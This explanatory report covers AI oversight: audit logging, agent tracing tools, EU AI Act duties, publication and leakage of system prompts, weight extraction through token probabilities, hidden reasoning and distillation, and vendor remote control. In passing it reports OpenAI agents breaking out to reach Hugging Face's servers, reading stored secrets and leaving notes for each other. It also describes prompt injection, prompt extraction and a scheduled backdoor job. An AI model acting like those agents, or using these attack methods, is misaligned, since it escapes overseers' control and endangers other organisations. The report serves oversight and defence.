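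Recovering the lost records was much harder. The failure affected 18 types of event, and OpenAI began rebuilding the records from other data. But it had stored the "actor" details nowhere else, so it could not restore who made each change or from what network address. For several types of update, it could recover only the most recent change to each item. A customer who found an unfamiliar API key from that winter might find a record of its creation, but not of who created it. OpenAI's account does not mention any misuse of the gap.

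OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in each type of event, which addresses the reason nobody noticed the earlier loss. It is also adding the actor details to a second data store, which makes another permanent loss less likely but gives an intruder a second place to look for users' network addresses.

### Actions that continue outside the scaffold

Even a log that works perfectly covers only what its recorder can observe. *AgentLoupe*, presented at a workshop in autumn 2026, demonstrates this with an attacker who gets an agent to schedule an hourly job on its computer. The job later connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker control.

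| Stage | What the scaffold records | What the operating system can record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets up the job | The prompt, the answer and the tool call | The files the agent wrote |
| The agent finishes | The end of the trace | The end of the agent's process |
| An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job | Nothing | A new process, started by the scheduler |
| The job connects to the attacker | Nothing | A network connection |

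An engineer who reads only the scaffold's log sees a successful tool call and no harm afterwards. The operating system's records include the connection but not the conversation that led to it. AgentSight, an earlier tool, is designed to combine the two by following the processes an agent starts and matching events that happen close together in time. It can't link them here because the scheduler, not the agent, starts the job, and does so an hour later.

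AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to each exchange between the agent and the model. The label passes to any file the agent writes, then to any process that opens or runs the file, and then to that process's network connections. When the hourly job runs, its connection carries the label of the conversation that created it. The researchers also tested a case in which one agent session left a harmful instruction in a file and a later session obeyed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. Agents at OpenAI similarly left notes on a shared server for others to find, but nobody has tested AgentLoupe on an incident of that size.

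The tool slowed three ordinary programming tasks by between 4.5% and 8%, which many companies would probably accept. Its accuracy is less certain, because the researchers tested it on only two attacks and have not measured how often it misses a link or adds a false one. If labels spread too freely, they could connect an agent to almost everything on the machine.

AgentLoupe is also a powerful read hook because it captures messages between the agent and the model on the machine, before encryption and after decryption. It stores them in a database, shows them on a web page and sends them to a language model for analysis. An intruder who reached that database could read conversations that encryption had protected on the network. The paper does not test how well the tool protects its own records.

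### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some recording in high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and judging whether a person can repay a loan. The shop's refund agent probably would not count as high-risk. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

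Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think it presents a risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets those people intervene, including through a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance.

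None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

The duties to record and to secure conflict most clearly in the six-month rule. A security team would often prefer to delete sensitive logs sooner, and when the provider and the deployer both hold logs, two stores need defending. Data protection law can shorten the period, but a company would have to work out when it does. For most systems, the Act also does not specify what the record of an event must contain. A company may therefore store every prompt because it fears a regulator's questions, or little more than times and error codes because it fears a breach.

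Article 14's stop button creates a similar conflict, because it has to be easy for an overseer to reach and hard for anyone else. OpenAI aims to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. This would have been useful in July 2026, but it would also let anyone who could cause false alarms halt the company's work.

Security tools can become targets. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from one of the company's stores, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Earlier that day, the same tool had raised the alert that started OpenAI's response.

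### When event data is enough

Critics of detailed records are right that an intruder can steal whatever a company stores, which in a trace store can include everything customers typed. But many important questions don't require the full text. Companies can often answer them from event data, which records who or what acted, when, on what and with what result.

| Question | The least a record must hold to answer it |
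|---|---|
| Did the refund go through? | Event data |
| Who created this API key? | Event data, including the actor |
| Has the logging stopped? | Counts of each type of event |
| Did this agent cause a later action? | Event data with labels like AgentLoupe's |
| What did an intruder do on the servers? | Event data and the commands the intruder ran |
| Did the agent do what the customer asked? | The customer's words and the agent's actions |
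| Did an outsider's text redirect the agent? | Everything the model read |
| Why did the agent act as it did? | Raw reasoning, if it is readable and reliable |

OpenAI's audit-log failure shows how much event data can matter. The lost actor details would have taken up little space and contained no conversations, but customers who kept no records of their own had no substitute for them. At Hugging Face, a list of times and results would not have been enough, because investigators had to read the actual attack commands and the log referred to working credentials. They did not need the intruder's reasoning to find and repair the damage.

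Full text is needed mostly for questions that set agents apart from ordinary software. Event data would not have revealed the mistake of the agent that cancelled a patient's appointment too early. It also would not reveal a prompt injection, because the evidence is in the text the model read.

Answering some of these questions requires keeping the text only briefly. A monitor can check a conversation for prompt injection as it happens and save only the result. But searching for a pattern that nobody had thought of requires older text. OpenAI's agents first left a file on the company's software server on 20 April and reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 82 days later. If OpenAI had deleted all text after 30 days, it would no longer have had the text from April when the agents reached Hugging Face.

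This favours different retention rules for test records and customer records. A developer can justify keeping the full text of its own test runs for a long time, because they usually contain little about real people. The shop has less reason to keep every complaint about a kettle, with the customer's name and address, for as long. Test records still need protection, because they can contain secrets such as the working credentials for Hugging Face that appeared in the agents' notes to each other in July.

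## The case for publishing prompts, and what providers still withhold

Some people favor publishing parts of an AI system that developers usually hide, starting with the system prompt. Users would then know what the developer told the model to do, and anyone who stole the prompt would learn nothing new.

The security argument for publishing prompts rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short, and its owner can replace it within minutes of a theft, but the design is much harder to replace and too many people handle it for it to stay secret long.

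In the online shop, the payment key is the key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the system prompt, with its refund policy and £100 limit, is part of the design. If the limit exists only in the prompt, anyone who persuades the model to ignore it can get a larger refund. If the refund tool itself rejects anything over £100 that staff have not approved, a customer who has read the whole prompt still cannot exceed the limit without approval.

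The principle requires that the shop would stay secure if its prompts were published, but it does not require the shop to publish them. The reasons for publishing have more to do with oversight than with security.

### Why models reveal their prompts

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to give the system prompt more weight, but nothing in the network prevents it from copying that prompt into an answer. Telling the model to keep its instructions secret only adds another instruction, which it may not follow every time.

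In 2023, Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot instructions that included keeping its internal name, Sydney, secret. People used prompt injection to expose the instructions, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from May 2025. Extracting prompts has since become a hobby. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes what its maintainers present as the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

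In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers to treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. Developers should keep credentials out of it and leave permissions to ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires. Hiding the prompt's wording would achieve little anyway, because an attacker can work out many of the rules by using the system and watching what it refuses.

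OWASP is not entirely consistent about this. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and OWASP lists such limits among the internal rules a company should keep confidential. But an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it.

Severity scores for these leaks show the same confusion. Open WebUI, a program for hosting chat assistants on one's own servers, let ordinary users read the prompts that administrators had set. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 and cites the OWASP entry in support. But by OWASP's main argument, the leak matters only if an administrator put something sensitive in a prompt. In the SRLabs case, the researchers got into the admin console through the exposed password, not the exposed prompt. The Open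 WebUI score is still defensible, since the software's developers cannot know what administrators write in their prompts.

### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Few companies publish their prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven developers in July 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their own chat services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their most advanced systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had released their models' weights, so anyone running them could write a new prompt, but none of the three disclosed the prompt used in its own hosted service.

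Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can see what changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a public history of the prompts and a script that checks them for changes once a day. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison's automated summary also lists the removal of rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as one against inviting them to keep talking. People who worry about the influence of chatbots would want to know about that change, and they would have had trouble noticing it without the published text.

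But the published text is only part of what Claude receives. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish there. According to Willison, the company also leaves out the prompts for its agent products Claude Code and Cowork.

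These omissions make changes hard to interpret. Fable 5's published prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, but Fable 5.1's omitted that rule. When Willison asked, the model could still describe when it would end a conversation, and it attributed the rules to separate blocks of instructions that the app adds for each feature. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's admission that other versions exist. A rule that disappears from the published prompt may therefore have been moved rather than deleted, and the same could be true of the rules about dependence.

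xAI began publishing prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them. The collection covers the main chat assistant, a search summariser and a feature called "Grok Explain", according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. It was incomplete when it mattered most. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt that encouraged it not to worry about causing offence. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

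Outsiders have some ways to check whether a published prompt is the one in use. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. This is fairly good evidence that the passage was in use, but such a test cannot show what else the prompt contained.

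Leaks provide another check on published prompts, because anyone can compare a leaked copy with the official text. In June 2026 a nearly complete copy of Claude Fable 5's prompt appeared on GitHub. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) put its length at 3,826 lines. However, an extracted prompt may not be the one it appears to be. In July 2025 a user seemed to have extracted part of the prompt for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, but Willison cautioned that the model might have run a search and returned the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

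To confirm that a published prompt matches the one in use, an auditor would need access to the provider's servers. Without such an audit, a provider could still publish its prompts automatically from the files its service loads, including the text added for each feature. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider, but it could no longer mislead them by forgetting to update a page.

### What an attacker learns from a published prompt

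Publishing a prompt does help attackers somewhat. Anthropic's rule on song lyrics lists several ways people try to get around it, so a reader learns which tricks the company expects and can look for others. OWASP describes an attacker who extracts a prompt that forbids running code and then writes a prompt injection to defeat that rule.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when everything but the key is known, does not help much here because a rule about song lyrics has no key. If the model's tendency to follow the rule is the only thing enforcing it, any information that helps attackers weaken that tendency is of some use to them.

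Supporters of publication can reply, as OWASP does, that attackers would find most of the rules by trial and error. This is true, but trial and error takes time, and a provider may notice an account that makes hundreds of forbidden requests. An attacker who has read the prompt can skip some of that work and is less likely to get caught.

The advantage still seems small for rules whose failure does little damage, such as the one about song lyrics. Where failure would be serious, the developer needs a separate safeguard outside the model anyway, and can publish the prompt while keeping that safeguard's settings private. For example, the shop could publish its £100 limit but not the software that checks for customers who repeatedly claim £99.

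### Token probabilities and the theft of a layer

A developer can rewrite a leaked prompt in an afternoon, but replacing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is far more expensive. Some ordinary-looking outputs can reveal a few of those weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities to recover one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

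The layer they recovered is the last one, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The calculation is a multiplication:

scores = W × g

Here g is a list of h numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and W is a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token. The model converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The model's width, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's early LLaMA models, for instance, h was between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. Because so many scores come from so few numbers, the scores are related to each other. With enough scores, the researchers could work out h and then W, apart from some ambiguity about how the model arranges its internal numbers.

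The researchers found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved extracting its models' layers beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

A model's last layer alone is not enough to run a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues call it a relatively small part, useful mainly because it hints at the model's total size, which companies had kept secret, and perhaps because it could help with later attacks. They are more concerned that an outsider could get any exact weights at all, because someone might extend the method.

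The attack on OpenAI's models used two features available to all the company's customers. One was a read hook that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other was a write hook, called logit bias, that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Limits like these probably don't hinder overseers much, because someone who wants to know where a model was unsure needs the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, not exact scores for the whole vocabulary.

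### Raw reasoning and distillation

A model's raw reasoning is much more useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Yet major providers now read this reasoning themselves and give customers at most a summary.

Providers have a safety reason for not showing a model's reasoning. If customers could read all of it, a provider would be tempted to train the model to make it presentable, and OpenAI found in earlier research that training directly on the reasoning can make it useless for monitoring. There is also a practical reason. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) observes that open models, which do reveal their reasoning, often produce long and confusing text, and thinks it probably makes sense to keep this text separate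 from what users normally see.

The practical reason would justify hiding reasoning by default, but not refusing to show it to a customer who asks. Providers mostly defend that refusal by citing distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but a rival can also distil a company's model without permission. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains the method as well as the answer.

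In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory released on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale, taking billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. DeepSeek allegedly got models to write out reasoning that their providers meant to withhold, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

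Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the agencies date R1's release to early 2025. SecureWorld also notes that they give no direct evidence that the Chinese government probably knew. These problems don't undermine the general accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who took what.

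The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the companies should not tell those customers, but should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. Companies would need to distinguish these groups, and a researcher who sends thousands of test questions can look a lot like a distiller. If a provider mistook a researcher for a distiller, the researcher could unknowingly publish results for a weaker model than the one other customers use.

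Anthropic has become steadily more restrictive about showing its models' reasoning. In early 2025 it showed customers the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting now returns raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it. Several of these models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in an answer. Customers pay for all reasoning tokens, whether or not they see any of the reasoning.

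*Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, a user complaint posted in June 2026, describes trying to inspect the agent's reasoning and finding only encrypted text. The post warns readers to understand this before they promise anyone an audit trail. The warning is sound because a summary can leave out the sentence that mattered, and the customer has no original to compare it with. If the shop's agent refunded the wrong person, the shop could see what the agent did, but only the provider could read the reasoning behind it.

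Much of the evidence that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor comes from the companies that built them. Outside researchers who cannot read the reasoning also have no direct way to check that evidence.

### Secrets that customers could not see

Withholding reasoning has also created a security problem for customers. A provider can return the reasoning in encrypted blocks instead of storing it, and the customer's software sends the blocks back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. Developers who shared session logs often published these blocks too, without knowing what was in them.

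*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) showed that outsiders could recover the contents of these blocks for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The basic flaw was that a block would work in a different conversation or account from the one that produced it. The researchers recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information from 315,320 blocks in public repositories. That is only about one credential for every 1,700 blocks, but a single working credential can be enough for a break-in.

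If the reasoning had been readable, developers could have searched it for passwords before publishing their logs. People who keep logs also cannot redact secrets at the time of recording if they cannot read the text.

Anthropic has since tightened its system. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, four of its recent models now accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked account. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also checks for edits to the earlier part of the conversation. Such edits were a common technique in distillation. Anthropic runs the same check on some other models for accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

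The first change directly protects developers who share logs. The second mainly benefits Anthropic and inconveniences some developers. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages, such as shortening a long conversation. Those who do so now have to change their software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use significantly more tokens.

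### What a leak gives away and what secrecy costs

When deciding whether to keep something secret, a developer can weigh how much a leak would help attackers against how much secrecy hinders oversight.

| Item | What an attacker gains from a leak | What overseers lose through secrecy | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Access to whatever they open | Almost nothing | Keep secret, and out of the prompt |
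| Permission limits | Little, if separate software enforces them | Knowledge of what the agent may do | Publish once software enforces them |
| Rules on tone and content | Hints about what to try | Knowledge of what the developer told the model, and of changes | Publish, including the blocks for each feature |
| Settings of fraud filters | A way around the filter | A check on whether the filter is fair | Show to auditors |
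| Exact token scores | Some of the model's weights | Little | Restrict |
| Raw reasoning | Training material for rivals, and sometimes secrets | Evidence of why the model acted as it did | Share in small amounts |

Raw reasoning is the hardest case because it is very useful to both attackers and overseers. Attackers need far more of it, though. The advisory describes distillation campaigns that ran to millions of exchanges, whereas the outside investigators of the July 2026 break-in needed only about 1,300 transcripts for most of their work. A shop that wants to know why its agent refunded the wrong customer needs the reasoning from only one run. A provider could therefore release the reasoning from particular runs to customers and researchers who have a reason to ask for it. It would have to verify who was asking, because distillers use many fake accounts and could collect a little from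 each.

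## The case against standing remote control by vendors

The company that built the shop's refund agent might ask for a permanent login so that it can repair faults in the agent, edit its instructions and switch it off in an emergency. This would give the company standing remote control, the power to change or stop a customer's system at any time without asking. Even people who trust the company may oppose this, because someone else could end up using the login, such as a thief, a dishonest employee or a government that orders the company to act. The company probably has similar logins at hundreds of other shops, so a single theft could give the thief access to all of them.

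The argument is older than AI agents, and its best-known version concerns encrypted messages.

### Keys Under Doormats

In 2015, officials in the United States and Britain wanted technology companies to guarantee that investigators could read encrypted data. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists argued in response, in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), that nobody could provide this access without making ordinary users much less secure.

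Abelson and colleagues' argument is partly about complexity. They expected access for investigators to introduce security flaws that are hard to detect. Extra features interact with existing ones in ways that nobody planned, and this one is unusually hard to test because investigators use it in secret.

They also argued that the access would concentrate risk. A company, an agency or a third party would have to hold the keys, and an attacker who stole them could read everything they open. Many messaging systems avoid this danger by discarding each key soon after using it, so a later theft reveals little, but a company that must be able to reopen old messages can't discard its keys.

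This was largely a prediction about systems that did not yet exist. But telephone and network companies had already built similar access into their systems, and attackers have taken over some of it.

### Athens, Juniper and Salt Typhoon

In 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece. The targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military officers, activists and journalists, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007).

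Ericsson supplied Vodafone Greece's exchanges, the computers that route calls, with parts of a wiretapping feature for the authorities already installed. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the equipment, software and passwords that activated it. Vodafone Greece had not paid. The intruders put their own software into four exchanges, where it used the dormant feature and hid the taps. Vodafone also lacked the management program that normally sets up and records taps, so unauthorised ones were harder to notice.

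A fault exposed the operation. On 24 January 2005 an exchange began logging failed deliveries of text messages from another operator, according to BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair*. Vodafone's technicians could not explain the errors and sent a copy of the exchange's software to Ericsson, which reported on 4 March that the software contained an unauthorised program. Vodafone Greece's chief executive ordered the program's removal, which ended the tapping but probably also warned whoever was listening. The authorities had arrested nobody by July 2007, when The Register (2007) reported that speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies.

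The Athens case strongly supports the argument of Abelson and colleagues. Vodafone had no use for the wiretapping feature, but because it was already there, the intruders avoided much of the work of building their own.

The second case concerns firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change added a master password that gave administrator access. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies use between offices. The technology news site CIO reported that Juniper found both changes in an internal code audit and released corrected software.

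Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined the VPN change. The firewalls got their secret random numbers from a generator called Dual EC, which uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and a hidden number s that changes at every step. In simplified form:

output = s × Q

next hidden number = s × P

Someone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q can multiply an output by d to get s × P, the next hidden number, and predict everything the generator produces from then on. Nobody else can work out d in any practical amount of time, so whoever chooses the points can keep d as a private key to the generator. The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another point, so predicting the output then required a different d.

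Juniper had said in 2013 that its firewalls included protection against this weakness. Checkoway and colleagues found that the protective step never ran, so the firewalls had been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who could choose Q. The intruders' 2012 change stayed in place for about three years. Customers had little chance of noticing it because their VPNs kept working.

The Juniper case fits the argument less closely than the Athens case, because nobody has shown that Juniper included Dual EC to give anyone access. But the intruders had to change very little to exploit an existing weakness, and Abelson and colleagues feared the same would happen to access built on purpose.

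The third case began with a 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and reached the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, according to a part of the statement quoted by TechTarget.

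Officials began investigating in late spring and early summer 2024. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, later wrote that her agency had previously detected the same hackers on federal networks.

The privacy group EPIC (2025) says the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required. Officials disagree, and told The Record that the wiretap system was "one of several targets". A senior FBI official said the hackers did not always enter through it. At two of the companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).

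EPIC's account is therefore too simple, but the case still supports the argument about concentration. A list of the people a government is watching is extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and the law had led each company to compile one. The hackers would still have got in without the wiretap systems, but they would have found less to steal.

### How a vendor can change an AI system

A wiretap is a read hook, but AI vendors also hold many write hooks.

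The simplest form of remote control is a prompt edit. The vendor changes the system prompt, and new conversations follow the new text without retraining. A configuration flag is a setting, often stored on the vendor's server, that controls things such as whether a feature is on or which model answers. If the refund agents at several hundred shops all read their payment limit from such a flag, the vendor could raise the limit at every shop within minutes. The vendor may also have a control that stops the system.

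Activation steering works inside the model. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. To steer it, an engineer adds another list, v, of the same length:

new h = h + αv

The engineer often finds the steering vector v by running the model on texts that show some quality, such as politeness, and on similar texts that don't, then subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. The multiplier α sets how strongly v steers the model. Researchers have found that steering can weaken a model's safety training even when the chosen quality has nothing to do with safety.

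The hook used to steer the model normally belongs to whoever hosts it, and steering does not change the prompt. A shop that checked its agent's instructions every morning could not tell from them whether anyone had steered the model overnight.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI has twice said that an employee or other insider changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who founded xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's other founders, said that a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it after users objected.

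The second change had more visible effects. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, including some about baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt of Grok's reply account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the company, the new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated xAI's internal policies. xAI normally reviewed such changes, but whoever made this one had bypassed the review.

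The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the review had failed, so outsiders cannot confirm its account.

If the account is right, one person could change what a chatbot told a very large audience, and did so in the middle of the night. Users noticed because the edit was crude. A subtler edit, such as an instruction to describe a certain company a little more favourably, might have lasted for months.

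Reviewing edits also does not stop a bad change that the company itself approves. When Grok made antisemitic posts less than two months later, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt, but it did not call that line unauthorised.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government made the most prominent argument against a vendor's control of an AI system, but the vendor in question turned out to have very little control after delivery.

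The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

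Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026).

The two laws led to two lawsuits, with opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
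|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording for the act | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had largely abandoned its claim about remote access. She accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see the Pentagon's prompts. On 17 March, Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk of a harmful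 update. By the time of the ruling, the government said that real-time access was not its true concern and that Anthropic might "poison" a future model.

Lin was not persuaded. Each update to Claude is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Many other suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in their updates. Lin found that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal, and she held that punishing it for this violated the First Amendment.

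The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) without relying on remote access. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority took "manipulate" to cover open acts as well as hidden ones. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group. CCIA objects that this reading treats ordinary licence terms like sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on similar grounds, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate and deceptive acts.

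The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had for years argued for limits on AI, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract and acted against it only when negotiations over the contract term failed.

The courts' descriptions of particular events also differ in emphasis. The government had cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as evidence of the risk. Lin noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem after learning of it. Her ruling describes the dispute over the overseas operation as a comment by one Anthropic executive, after which the chief executive confirmed that the company had no objection.

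In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the appeals ruling, saying the court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The ruling gives opponents of standing remote control less support than this summary suggests. Anthropic exercised most of its influence during training, before the Pentagon received the model, so no rule about logins or stop controls would have removed that influence. The court also deferred to the Pentagon on national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in an earlier order the court had been reluctant to interfere "during an active military conflict".

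The worry about updates is better founded. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Testers can try thousands of realistic prompts and still miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this is true of every company's models, as the government conceded in California, so it is a weak reason to exclude only one company.

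The record describes a system over which the vendor has little control after delivery. A monitor in the government's version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. When an ordinary business rents Claude, however, Anthropic's safeguards can intervene in real time. If the refund agent uses a rented model, the shop depends on the provider's continued cooperation for every answer.

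### The case for being able to stop a model quickly

The best argument for central control comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when it would have been better for OpenAI to stop all its agents at once than to find and stop each one separately. A vendor also often learns of a fault before its customers do. If a trick lets anyone get refunds from the same agent at several hundred shops, a vendor with remote access can fix the fault everywhere that afternoon. Without remote access, shops that don't read the vendor's emails may stay vulnerable for months.

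OpenAI has since built a central system that tracks its research jobs, including training and tests of agents, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room* (November 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same month, makes the system part of a wider plan that also keeps frontier training off the live internet. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

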